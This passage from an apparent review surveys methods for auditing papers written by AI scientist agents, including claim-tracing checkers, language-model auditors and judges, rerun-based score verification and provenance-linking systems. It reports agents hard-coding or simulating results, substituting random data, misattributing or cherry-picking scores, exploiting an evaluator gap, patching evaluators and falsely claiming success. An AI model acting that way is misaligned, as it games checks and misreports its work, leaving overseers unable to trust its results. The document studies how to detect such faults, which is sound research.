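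They attribute the gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, not to how easy the agents' files are to search. Their evidence is that the checker found 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's traceable numbers in the labelled sample and 49% of the other agents'. But they had chosen the sample so that about 40% of the claims were certified, which pushes these two figures closer together whatever the checker's true recall is.

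The checker's recall can't be the same for every agent. To certify 76% of GPT-6 Astra's claims at a precision of 92%, it must have found at least 70% of the traceable ones, even if every claim was traceable. Its average recall across the labelled papers is only about a third, so some of the gap between agents probably comes from how clearly they label their results. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is less certain than the rest because it comes from just four papers with 113 claims.

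Claude Opus 5.5 is the hardest case to interpret. The benchmark's judge rated its papers almost as highly for integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of its claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looked at a few headline numbers, which were right, while many of the others aren't traceable. Of the 14 uncertified claims they read, some were traceable numbers in crowded sentences, and others were values that the agent had computed while writing and never saved. The 14% could also be the result of low recall, meaning that the checker missed many traceable numbers, and only more labelling of this agent's papers would settle the question.

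### What the checker can't handle

The checker ignores whole numbers, so it can't catch errors like the inflated epoch and seed counts that the benchmark's judge found. It also can't read results stored only in binary files or databases. Papers that aren't in LaTeX would need a different way of extracting the claims.

Values that an agent computes while writing are a bigger problem, because they may not be stored anywhere. Nguyen and Bagci examined a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers. Many were new calculations from the raw data, and almost all were right. A lookup that linked numbers to stored values through shared words caught only one of 13 errors and flagged 22 of 193 correct numbers. The checker's scoring is stricter than this lookup's, but it also depends on finding a stored value.

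Nguyen and Bagci also added a decoy check to their search of the ten repositories. This cut the share of shifted numbers that passed to 1.2%, close to the checker's 1.3%, but only 7.4% of the real numbers passed. The checker certified roughly the same share of numbers for the lowest-scoring agents in the benchmark, so its recall on other papers could be well below a third.

The checker has to use shared words to guess which result each sentence refers to, because the agents didn't record it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes that agents record this link. If an agent claimed a gain of 4.2 percentage points, a reviewer could then go straight to the relevant log entry and see whether the logged gain was smaller. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe this as a design that has not been implemented or tested.

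The checker also can't determine whether an experiment was sound. A hard-coded accuracy saved under the same labels as a real measurement gets the same context score, 0.62, and the checker certifies it as long as no decoy ties with it.

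## Controlled tests of language models as auditors

A language model can read the script that the rule-based checker ignores, so it may notice a line that sets the accuracy to 0.873 instead of computing it. FabScore's audit has a measured precision of 98.6% but no measured recall, so it doesn't show how often a model catches such faults. In a controlled test, the researchers know which items are faulty because they planted the faults or labelled the items by hand, so they can count the faults an auditor misses as well as its false alarms.

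### The paper alone, or the paper with its record

Luo and colleagues used such a test to measure how much logs and code help an auditor. They took research projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 and looked for four flaws: choosing easy benchmarks, training on the test data, reporting only flattering measures, and selecting experiments by their test results. For each flaw they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without. Training on the test data and reporting only flattering measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted these flaws. To plant training on the test data, they changed the code to include the test set in the training set and edited the logs to match.

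The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. For each project, it received a description of the task, rules for recognising one flaw, and either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. It then answered yes or no and explained why. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the paper alone, followed by the figure for the paper with logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | F1 |
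|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% | 0.61 → 0.76 |
| Training on test data | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% | 0.46 → 0.81 |
| Reporting only flattering measures | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% | 0.45 → 0.74 |
| Selecting experiments by test results | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% | 0.41 → 0.69 |
| Average | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47.0% → 78.3% | 44.3% → 30.0% | 0.48 → 0.75 |

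With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as a coin flip. The logs and code raised its average accuracy to 74%. The last column gives the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. With the full record, Gemini had a recall of 78.3% and a precision of about 72%, for an F1 of 0.75. An auditor that flagged every project would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 0.67. Gemini's F1 was lower than that with the paper alone and only slightly higher with the full record.

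The average gain of 23 points partly reflects how the researchers built the test. Accuracy rose by 34.5 and 24.5 points for the two flaws they planted, but by 15 and 16.5 points for the other two. Luo and colleagues say they changed the code and logs to plant one of the flaws, training on test data, but they don't mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, they contained no evidence of that flaw, so no auditor could have found it by reading the papers alone.

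The published accuracies also don't support the reported significance levels. Luo and colleagues report p-values below one in ten million for all four flaws. Recomputing them from 200 projects per setting gives a p-value that small only for training on test data. The other three range from about one in a million to 0.002. Each gain is still unlikely to be due to chance.

False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. An auditor of a real paper has to check for every flaw, and each check adds a chance of wrongly flagging a sound project. If the errors were independent, about 77% of sound projects would receive at least one false flag across the four checks, even when the auditor has the full record.

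Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code with AI-generated papers. They say each helps, but give no separate results for logs alone or code alone. Their test also doesn't cover absent or misattributed numbers, since all four flaws concern how a system produced or chose its results. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a current model.

### Tables with no record behind them

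Reviewers often have only the manuscript. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, tested whether a paper's tables are enough to identify invented results. They collected 1,012 recent human-written papers reporting experiments on language processing, and had GPT-4o write 976 papers on similar topics, with results tables but without running any experiments. The two sets contained 5,284 tables in total.

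Their method relies on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text. The model gives each token (a word, part of a word or a digit) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, in effect, choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

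TAB-AUDIT calculates one perplexity for a table's headings and labels, with the numbers masked, and another for the digits alone. It uses the difference between the two as a sign that the table was invented. The idea is that a language model can easily copy the look of a results table, with familiar datasets and methods, but has more trouble imitating the irregular numbers from real experiments. The program also measures the numbers directly. Invented tables repeated values more often, were more neatly sorted and had fewer decimal places than real ones. A classifier combines these features into one score per paper, using the median across the paper's tables.

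Huang and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to flag about 5% of human-written papers. At that threshold, the classifier flagged 93.3% of the papers by GPT-4o, whose papers it had been trained on, but only 21.8% of 197 papers by the newer GPT-5.2. If one in ten submissions were invented by a model like GPT-5.2, fewer than a third of the flagged papers would be invented.

People also found the tables hard to tell apart. Three doctoral students in computer science looked at 25 real and 25 invented tables without the surrounding papers. Their answers gave an area under the curve of 0.66, meaning that they found an invented table more suspicious than a real one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

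A flag from TAB-AUDIT shows only that a paper's tables resemble ones a language model made up. In the training data, every human-written paper counted as real and every AI-written paper was invented, so the classifier could have learned to recognise AI authorship as well as invention. It could therefore wrongly flag papers that AI scientist systems write about real experiments, and nobody has tested it on such papers. It is also unlikely to catch misattributed numbers, because they come from real measurements. Huang and colleagues describe it as a way to decide which papers people should read first, and say that its output is not evidence of misconduct.

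### One claim at a time

With a run record, an auditor can judge individual numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 their 211 hand-labelled results, one at a time. The model saw the same guide, text and three best-matching entries as the human annotators but, unlike them, couldn't open other files.

The model recognised 95% of the 158 traceable claims, while the rule-based checker had certified about half. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported claims, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted seven. It accepted none of the six absent numbers, probably because none of the entries it was given looked like a convincing source. Six cases are too few to show how it would handle invented numbers in general.

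The checker's smaller number of false acceptances doesn't make its approvals more reliable, because it also approves far fewer claims. On the 129 claims that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had kept out of all tuning, both methods had a precision of 89%. Their counts for each method and for the overlap are enough to work out the rest of this table:

| Accepted by | Claims | Traceable |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 52 | 51 |
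| The language model only | 50 | 40 |
| The checker only | 5 | 0 |
| Neither | 22 | 3 |

Almost all the claims that both the checker and the language model accepted were traceable, because the two methods make different mistakes. The checker counts shared words but ignores their meaning. Suppose the paper on the invented image classifier reports 89.1%, the accuracy of the abandoned variant, as the new method's accuracy. The claim's six context words are new, method, test, accuracy, image and classifier, and the words in the entry are results, variant, test and accuracy. The two sets share two words and contain eight distinct words in total, so the score is 2/√(8 × 6) = 0.29, well above the threshold of 0.12. If no decoy scores as high, the checker certifies a misattributed number. A language model can recognize that "variant" and "new method" refer to different things.

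The language model can also find sources that the checker misses because it can interpret words. It can read `acc` as accuracy and match an entry to the right number in a crowded sentence. However, this ability may also lead it to accept a source that is merely plausible. For example, the label `run_3/test_acc` doesn't show which method run 3 tested, but the model may accept the entry because the value matches and nothing contradicts the claim. It may also mistake a single seed's result for an average over seeds, since the two look much alike.

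A rejection from the language model is also much more informative than one from the checker. Of the 27 claims that the model didn't accept, 24 were unsupported, compared with only 29 of the 72 that the checker didn't certify. Alfaqeeh and colleagues propose using the model to sort only the uncertified claims, but the table suggests that it should check the certified ones too. Among those, it would have removed five of the checker's six errors without rejecting any traceable claims, though five cases are weak evidence.

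The model sees only the three entries the checker's search returns, so it can't find the right entry if the search misses it. The correct source for a misattributed number may be missing for the same reason. An agent that could open the files itself might do better, but this test didn't include one.

### Two judges, one set of papers

Judging a whole paper involves many such decisions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that all four gradings by GPT-6 Astra, the official judge in Into the Unknown, agreed on 90% of the items, and that the overall integrity verdict varied for only 11 of the 135 papers.

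This makes the judge repeatable, but not necessarily correct. A majority vote over four gradings corrects occasional slips, but not errors that the judge makes every time. For example, if the judge never opens the evaluation script and so misses every hard-coded accuracy, all four gradings will give the same wrong answer, and so will the vote.

A strict judge can also look consistent simply because it rarely passes a paper. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 papers four times. GPT-6 Astra's verdicts on whether a paper was both honest and complete matched 100% of the time, because it passed none of the 52.

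On integrity alone, GPT-6 Astra gave the same verdict in all four gradings for 86.5% of papers, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual integrity items, at 92.7% against 87.6%. A paper has to pass every item, so a change on one item changes the verdict only when the paper has passed all the others. Lee and colleagues suggest that more of GPT-6 Astra's changes were on papers that were already failing because of other items.

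Comparing two judges is a better test. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers using the official judge's instructions and rubric. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed six. The two disagreed on eight papers, seven of which only Claude Opus 5.5 passed. One judge must be wrong in each disagreement, so at least one of them was wrong on four or more of the 30 papers.

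Noise in Claude Opus 5.5's grading could explain some of the eight disagreements, but it is unlikely to explain all of them, since the model was consistently more lenient, failing 5.4 percentage points fewer integrity items on average. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the disagreements to different judgements rather than noise, because the model's repeat gradings matched on at least 98% of items, but it graded only four papers more than once. In the larger test by Lee and colleagues, the model's integrity verdict changed between gradings for 16 of 52 papers. At that rate, a single grading would differ from the usual verdict on roughly two to four of the 26 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had it grade only once.

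The Anthropic judge was most lenient towards agents built on Anthropic's own models. Their failure rate fell from 16.7% of items under the official judge to 8.1%. For OpenAI's agents it fell from 3.5% to 1.3%, a smaller drop in percentage points but a larger one in proportion. The differences between developers were also small enough to be due to chance, so the sample can't show whether the judge favoured agents built on Anthropic's models.

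Nobody has checked which judge was right on the 438 items where they disagreed. Lee and colleagues compared the official judge with the scientists' written criticisms of three papers per research problem. The judge agreed with all 41 comments about whether a paper had met its goal, and with 83% of the comments on major weaknesses that its rubric covered. These comments concerned the science, and no paper met the scientists' full standard, so we can learn little from this agreement about how often the judge faults sound work.

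*RECLAIM* (2026) compares a model directly with people, though on a different task. Agents tried to reproduce claims from machine-learning papers, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded each attempt from its files and transcript. Three people divided the 396 attempts among themselves and graded them without seeing the model's scores. The model's verdicts on whether an attempt had succeeded matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82. Since no two people graded the same attempt, we don't know how often they would have agreed, or whether 0.82 is close to the best achievable or well short of it.

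### Checking a few numbers out of many

Even an accurate judge can miss errors if it checks too few numbers. The rubrics in Into the Unknown have only about 2.4 items per paper on traceable numbers, while the papers by the Claude Opus 5.5 agent contain about 150 numbers each, counting only those the rule-based checker can read. An item may cover several numbers, but the judge probably still checks only a small share of the numbers in a paper.

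If 15 of the 150 numbers in a paper are wrong and the judge checks three at random, it will find no error about 73% of the time. It would have to check between 25 and 30 numbers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. In practice, a judge tends to check the main results instead of a random sample, and an agent may report those more carefully than its ablations.

This could explain why the judge rated the Claude Opus 5.5 agent so highly when the rule-based checker certified so few of its claims. The judge failed it on only 14% of the traceability items, against 39% to 58% for the six agents that never passed the integrity check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that 99% of the agent's values occurred somewhere in its result files, so missing files don't explain the checker's low figure. The disagreement between the judge and the checker could also come from the checker's low recall.

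### Whether a result follows from the code

A number can match its log and still be wrong if the log itself is wrong. In November 2026, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested whether a language model can notice this. Dong preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting any results. The study used CrossAudit, which combines fixed checks with a language model made by a different company from the one whose model wrote the work. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra audited them.

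Dong started with 74 programs that had passed the tests in SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems. Each program produced one number or a list of up to ten. Dong packaged each program with its inputs, a script to run it, a log, a result file and a one-paragraph report that noted the source of every number. Each package had a clean version and a faulty one.

In 49 of the faulty packages, the report, the result file and the log disagreed. The faults included a reversed sign, two swapped digits and a value taken from another test case. In the other 25, the report, the result file and the log all contained the same wrong value, either a thousand times too large or off by 5%, and only the code showed the error.

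The language model read each package four times, and a package counted as flagged if any reading produced an objection serious enough to block it.

| Package | Total | Flagged by the fixed check | Flagged by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files disagree | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| The same wrong value in every file | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Clean | 74 | 0 | 12 |

The fixed check followed each number's source note and compared the values. It found every disagreement and raised no false alarms, but it could not detect a wrong value that all the files shared. The language model often caught these errors by working out the value itself. In one case it calculated from the code that the difference between two probability distributions should be 1, but the report gave 1,000. Two of its 23 correct flags rested on faulty calculations.

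The model's perfect score on the 49 disagreements is weak evidence of its own ability, because its prompt included the fixed check's findings. The fixed check's perfect score depended on having a source note for every number, which ordinary papers don't have.

The 12 flags on clean packages amount to a false-flag rate of 16%, but eight of them pointed to real mistakes in how Dong had built the packages. For example, according to some reports, the program had run on inputs from a particular file, but the inputs were written into the test itself. The other four flags, on about 5% of the clean packages, were wrong. In an earlier trial, the auditor had also correctly flagged that no file carried out the run described in the report, so Dong added the script. However, language models did all the rating in the study, so no person checked which flags were sound.

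Dong also tested the same auditor on other kinds of work, where its results varied widely:

| What the auditor read | Readings | Faulty items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported results with the same wrong value in every file | 4 | 92% | 16% |
| Data tables with planted errors | 4 | 46% | 3% |
| Scientific code, with the whole problem as the task | 8 | 88% | 69% |
| Scientific code, with a single step as the task | 8 | 73% | 36% |
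| General code | 8 | 30% | 16% |
| General code, with one sentence added to the instructions | 8 | 61% | 37% |

The two rows for scientific code describe the same programs, each of which solved one step of a larger problem. When the instructions presented the whole problem as the task, the auditor sometimes flagged code for not solving all of it. Rewriting the instructions to make the single step the task nearly halved the flags on correct code, but the auditor also caught fewer faulty programs.

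The faulty programs in the general code were hard to catch because they had already passed the tests that the auditor could see. Adding a sentence that instructed the auditor to look for what those tests didn't cover doubled the share of faulty programs it flagged, but more than doubled the share of correct programs it flagged. The auditor caught 10.7% of the faulty general programs with one reading and 30.0% with eight, but each extra reading also gave it another chance to flag a correct program. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-flag rate, the instructions and the number of readings.

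The model's success with reported results may not carry over to larger experiments. The outputs were short enough for it to check with a few lines of arithmetic, but it can't tell by reading how many of 8,000 images a classifier will get right. This limit seems to matter even for the data tables, which had only 120 rows each. The model could reason well about a single row. It noticed, for example, that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres couldn't have an average radius of 1.6. But it flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, though a simple program finds duplicates at once, and none of the 20 in which Dong had shuffled part of the column to be predicted.

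## Rerunning the code when the log is missing or cannot be trusted

When an auditor doubts a logged figure and can't resolve the doubt by reading the code, the next step is to rerun the script. Often there is no log, and rerunning is the only option. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, 83% of the systems release their code, but only 38% release execution traces and the random seeds needed to repeat a run exactly.

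A rerun shows only what the submitted code produces on the auditor's machine. The result can differ from a number that was reported honestly, and a match does not mean the paper has any value.

### Logs that agree with a false result

*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes Earth-science agents that responded to a failed download by filling variables with random numbers. The variable names suggested output from a scientific model, so any value the script logged would have had a plausible label. The developers now use a checking program that treats this pattern in the code as a reason to stop, and it has caught real cases. They also banned synthetic substitutes, so a tool that can't reach its real data source must return an explicit failure naming what is missing. This gives agents an acceptable way to report that an experiment couldn't be run, which the MLR-Bench prompt did not.

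A rerun can expose a simulated result if the script's output varies between runs. Suppose the script for the invented image classifier draws its accuracy at random from values around 0.87. Without a fixed seed, a rerun might print 0.861 instead of 0.873, and the auditor would notice. If the script fixes the seed, or simply sets the accuracy to 0.873, every rerun will print 0.873. The auditor then has to read the code, or change the input and see whether the output changes. For example, shuffling the test labels should lower the accuracy, so a script that still reports 87.3% isn't measuring it.

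*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tested agents that reproduce published social-science results by writing their own scripts. GPT-5.4-mini searched the scripts for printed statistics that had not been calculated from the dataset, and classed 293 runs as clean and 42 as not clean. Reproductions from the clean runs averaged about a C, and the others averaged between a C and a D. Typing in the numbers therefore didn't seem to improve grades, though agents may have resorted to it mainly on tasks they were already failing.

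When a rerun would cost too much, an auditor can look for evidence that the experiment was run. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) asks agents to improve on published results in 48 research repositories. An agent that has trained a model should leave a saved copy of the model, files with recent dates, and a log in which the error falls over many batches of data. The benchmark checks for all of these, and also for hard-coded values and logs that don't match the score the agent returns.

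With a standard agent framework, the checks flagged 33.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's six-hour runs and 47.9% of its twelve-hour runs. For GPT-5, the figures were 10.9% and 9.4%. With a framework that Moukpe and colleagues designed, the checks flagged no runs by either model. The team did not estimate how often the checks raise false alarms or miss a fake, so some unflagged runs may contain fakes. Both models also date from 2025.

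### Experiments smaller than the paper describes

A number can come from a real run and match its log even though the run was a different experiment from the one the paper describes. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this mismatch in 30 attempts by AI agents to reproduce well-known machine-learning papers from 12 fields. Their software, ABE-Ralph, starts from a file listing the original paper's claims, datasets, comparison methods and essential components. After each run, it compares the agent's result file, report and code with that list.

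Thirteen runs were clean, and 17 had at least one problem. The counts below add up to 33 because many runs had several.

| Problem | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | For DDIM, a faster way of generating images, the agent finished 4 of 12 planned conditions |
| Unauthorised change to the procedure | 6 | The agent trained PEGASUS, which summarises text, from scratch instead of starting from the pretrained version |
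| Central method or comparison missing or replaced | 5 | The agent queued the comparison methods for SimCLR, an image-learning method, but never ran them |
| Conclusion reversed by the small scale | 4 | An image model called the Vision Transformer lost to older networks after training on a small dataset |
| Correct results saved under an unexpected name | 2 | A result file used "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" |

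The PEGASUS run shows how a cut in training can reverse a finding. The agent trained the model for three epochs on 50,000 samples. The model scored 32% below one rival and 55% below another, although the original paper had reported PEGASUS as the best. An auditor who compared these scores with the log would have found nothing wrong. Rerunning the code wouldn't have helped either, because the same small experiment gives much the same result the second time. The auditor has to compare the dataset, the number of epochs and the starting model with those in the original paper.

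The report was false about PPO, a method for training agents by trial and error. All nine runs on simulated robots crashed, but the report claimed success at this kind of continuous control based on a run of CartPole, a much simpler balancing task.

Yu and colleagues also warn that agents replace learned components with lookup functions that already hold the answers. Such a function would score very well, and the log would record the score correctly. Their example is a system that retrieves documents and generates answers from them. According to the main text, the generator failed to compile and the agent replaced it with a search for exactly matching text. But according to the appendix, the generator answered from its own memory when retrieval failed, getting 1.8% of answers exactly right, compared with 42.1% when retrieval worked. The two accounts describe different faults, so this case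 is weak evidence that the substitution happened.

The counts also need some caution because the software sorted problems into types by searching the audit's output for phrases such as "from scratch" and "time budget", which can't distinguish a hidden shortcut from one that the agent disclosed. Some shortcuts were probably unavoidable, because the one task file that Yu and colleagues print allows 18 hours on a laptop graphics card and asks for a reduced-scale reproduction. A hard-coded value would pass their check on numbers. The formula in the main text compares each result with the original paper's, but the procedure in the appendix checks only that the result file has an entry for every dataset and for the method under test.

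### Rerunning the submitted solution

A rerun is better suited to the narrower question of whether the submitted code produces the score in the paper. Meng and colleagues call this check score verification, and it is one of four in their Chain-of-Evidence audit. They had five AI scientist systems write 15 papers each about five problems in computer systems. In Prism, for example, the task is to place language models on graphics processors, and in Cloudcast it is to send data between clouds cheaply. Each problem has an official evaluator, a program that scores any solution, so most papers have one headline score to check.

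A language model extracts the score reported in the paper. The auditors then run the submitted solution through the official evaluator five times. They excluded one of the five problems because its score depends partly on hardware speed, leaving 12 papers per system.

A paper passes if its score is close enough to the average of the reruns. The largest difference allowed, as a share of that average, is

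max(1%, 3σ / |mean|)

where "mean" is the average of the five rerun scores and σ is their standard deviation. If the evaluator gives almost the same score every time, the limit is 1%. If the scores vary, the limit widens.

One paper by AutoResearchClaw, about scheduling database transactions, reported a score of 3,311, and the reruns averaged 3,214. The difference is 97, or 3.0% of the average, and the paper narrowly failed the audit. The limit is three times the standard deviation of the rerun scores, divided by their average. If the five rerun scores had a standard deviation of 30, the limit would be 3 × 30 / 3,214 = 2.8% and the paper would fail, but a standard deviation of 35 would raise the limit to 3.3% and the paper would pass.

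Five runs are too few to measure σ well. If they give a standard deviation of 30 and the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 18 to 86. When the limit is based on noise, a correctly reported score from a single run would fail about 5% of the time. It would fail more often if the system had run its solution several times and reported the best score.

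| System | Scores that matched | Main causes of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | None |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | One paper treated a cost as a score to maximise |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | Differences of 1–4%, and one paper with no score |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | Missing helper files, a patched evaluator, unseeded randomness |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | Scores from other runs, settings that changed on rerunning, a different metric |

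Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, the system that did best. It compares the headline score with its best run while it writes, so its design suits this test. Meng and Pfister (2026) call ScientistOne an experimental research prototype in *Science One Framework*. The team had to adapt the other four systems to the benchmark, including by patching 19 source files in AI-Researcher. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the original developers might have got better results from their own systems. With 12 papers per system, the gap between 12 matches and 5 is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but chance could plausibly explain the gap between 12 and 9.

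### Why the scores didn't match

The AI Scientist v2 searches for solutions in four stages, the last of which consists of ablations. One of its Prism papers reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted solution scored 22.79. The higher score came from an ablation run that tested a different version of the program. The model that wrote the paper had received summaries of all four stages and took the number from the wrong one, so 25.39 is a misattributed number in the terms used above. An auditor who only searched the run record for 25.39 would have found it and might have accepted it, but the rerun showed that it didn't belong to the submitted solution.

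Three other papers by the same system had this fault. Meng and colleagues call it cherry-picking and say the writing model chose the most favourable score available. But one of the four papers reported a score 4.7% worse than its solution achieved, which looks more like a mistake than cherry-picking.

The team's changes to the system may be partly to blame. The AI Scientist v2 normally has a language model choose the best solution, then writes the paper from that choice. The team added a rule that picks the solution with the highest score instead. The two methods chose different algorithms in all 15 runs, and the team didn't regenerate the papers. Meng and colleagues also describe the selection inconsistently. In one appendix, they say the new rule covered all four stages, but that rule would not have picked a solution scoring 22.79 over an ablation scoring 25.39, since higher is better on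 Prism. In another, they say the choice came from the first two stages, which fits the scores.

Two more of this system's papers failed because their solutions behaved differently when rerun. Each solution tuned its settings in a loop that ran only if a certain environment variable was unset. The variable was unset during the original search but set during the audit, so the rerun skipped the tuning and used default settings. One solution's score fell from 26.26 to 22.34. The original score was genuine, but the agent had broken the task's rules by tuning against the official evaluator.

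Many of AutoResearchClaw's failures also had causes other than false reporting. Five of its 15 solutions needed helper files that existed only in the original experiment folder. When the auditors ran these solutions without the files, the solutions crashed and the evaluator returned a fallback score. For Cloudcast, the system had used its own copy of the evaluator, which included a patch missing from the official version, so the same solution received two different scores. The scheduling solutions used random numbers without a fixed seed, and their scores varied by 2–3% from run to run. These are faults in the submission because they prevent others from reproducing the score, but they don't prove that the system reported a score it never obtained.

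Other failures were serious reporting errors involving numbers that could still match their logs exactly. One AutoResearchClaw paper gave a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 because the system had calculated an internal quantity and presented it as the benchmark score. The DeepScientist paper that failed claimed that higher was better on a measure of cost, which made the worst result, the baseline's 1,035.1, look like the best.

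Meng and colleagues reviewed every flagged score by hand and confirmed 22 errors, including some in papers on the problem they had left out of the main results. In 13 cases, the paper and the rerun used the same metric but gave different values. Nine of these differences were within 5%, small enough to be random variation, but the paper's score was better in all nine. If the differences were random, the paper's score would be worse about half the time, and all nine would favour the paper only once in 512 tries. Reporting the best of several noisy runs would explain the pattern without any invented numbers.

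### When the rerun matches and the result is still flawed

One of the five problems is to rearrange a table so that a language model can reuse more of the text it has already processed. The evaluator checked the number of rows and characters but not whether each value was still in its proper column, so a solution could raise its score by moving values between columns. Solutions by three systems, including ScientistOne, exploited this gap. DeepScientist's solution, which scored 0.697 this way, and ScientistOne's both passed score verification, because rerunning the code repeats the exploit. A separate check, in which five language-model judges look for broken rules, should have caught both, but only two judges flagged DeepScientist's solution and one flagged ScientistOne's.

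A matching score also doesn't show that the paper describes the method in the code. The AutoResearchClaw paper with the score of 3,311 presented an algorithm called STAR, whose main features were a fast way to detect conflicts and an estimate of each schedule's cost that takes little compute, but the submitted code had neither. The paper would have passed score verification if the tolerance had been slightly wider.

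*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) shows more clearly that correct numbers don't guarantee sound conclusions. A reviewer in the study's own pipeline reran the code for the first drafts of five papers by autonomous agents and reproduced the reported numbers in all of them, but four drafts still needed major revision and the fifth minor revision. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. In another draft, control runs on scrambled data produced changes as large as those from the real data. Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule for qualifying its claim in that situation, but it didn't apply the rule in the abstract.

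A rerun can match the paper's numbers without repeating any of the experiment if the script just reads saved results and prints them. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) presents Artisan, an agent that writes scripts to regenerate the tables in published papers. To guard against this problem, it counts copied results as a type of failure. Artisan reproduced 44 of 60 tables.

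One of those tables shows that a paper's numbers can be correct even when they differ from the stored output. The paper reported p-values adjusted for the number of tests, but the code recorded the raw p-values before adjusting them. Artisan's first script produced the raw values, which didn't match the table. After Artisan added the adjustment, the values matched.

### Asking the authors what should run

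The researchers who wrote that paper could have explained the discrepancy in a sentence. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, describe an audit that collects such explanations in advance. They ran it on 36 papers accepted by the STAI-X 2026 conference. They don't present the papers as AI-written, but the procedure could work for any paper with code.

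For each table or figure, authors fill in one row of a checklist with the command that produces it, the expected output, the running time, and how far the numbers may differ from the paper. They also state whether the submitted materials can reproduce all, part or none of the result. An AI agent then has up to 30 minutes per result to run the code and compare the output with the paper. A second agent checks the first one's evidence and judges whether the authors need to explain or repair anything.

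Human reviewers approve each request before it goes to the authors, compare the regenerated figures with the published ones, and decide when a problem is settled.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented table that gives the root mean squared errors of two models as 0.80 and 0.60. The authors' command runs successfully but prints 0.64 and 0.36, far outside the declared tolerance of 0.001. The script never took the square root, so it printed the squares of the published values. Once the authors correct the script, the output matches the table.

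The real audit covered 133 results, 74 of them figures and 59 tables:

| What happened when the agent ran the code | Results | Needed action from the authors |
|---|---|---|
| It produced new output | 48 | 3 |
| It produced no new output | 85 | 17 |

In four out of five failed runs, the authors therefore had nothing to fix. The most common obstacle was a lack of time or computing power, which prevented full reproduction of 68 results. Three other runs succeeded but produced output that was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

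The 20 requests covered ten papers, and nine of the requests concerned a single paper. Missing code was the most common problem, with 14 requests. All ten author teams updated their code, and two also revised their manuscripts. The reviewers eventually closed every request, but in six cases the agent had recommended closure after confirming that the missing code was now there, without reproducing the full result.

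The reviewers also overruled the agent. In one case, the agent reported a calculation as missing because it wasn't in the script named in the checklist, but a reviewer found it elsewhere in the code. Dong and colleagues cite a similar mistake in a project to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. The project's organisers said one paper's result was wrong, then withdrew the claim when they discovered they had compared running times in different units.

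To measure the effect of the checklist, Dong and colleagues repeated the audit on 39 results from the ten papers, three times with the completed checklist and three times with a blank one. The agent asked for action on 22, 25 and 21 results with the completed checklist, and on 28, 29 and 27 with the blank one. The authors' explanations removed about a fifth of the requests. Identical audits also gave different counts, so a single audit isn't fully reliable.

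The checklist can also cause the agent to miss an error. The authors' instructions for one table were to assemble it from saved results, and all three agents with the checklist did so without rerunning the experiments. One agent with the blank checklist examined the code that had generated the data and found that its threshold differed from the paper's. The risk would be greater if an AI scientist system filled in its own checklist, because the system whose numbers are in doubt would choose which command the auditor runs.

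## Systems that link each number to its record while writing

Several systems that write papers now record the source of each number as they write it, so an auditor doesn't have to work it out afterward. Their builders' tests suggest that this removes most copying errors, provided the system checks each number against its source strictly and automatically. It gives much less protection against numbers from the wrong run, flawed experiments or overly broad conclusions.

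### Numbers a reader can click

Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024) presented an early example, data-to-paper, in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, which the journal NEJM AI published in 2025. The system takes an existing dataset and its description, then guides ChatGPT models through 17 steps, from choosing a question to writing the paper.

Before the model writes the results section, a program gives every number in the tables and other outputs its own label. The model has to link each number it writes to the matching label. The program then checks that every number has a link and that each link matches its label. If either check fails, it returns the section to the model.

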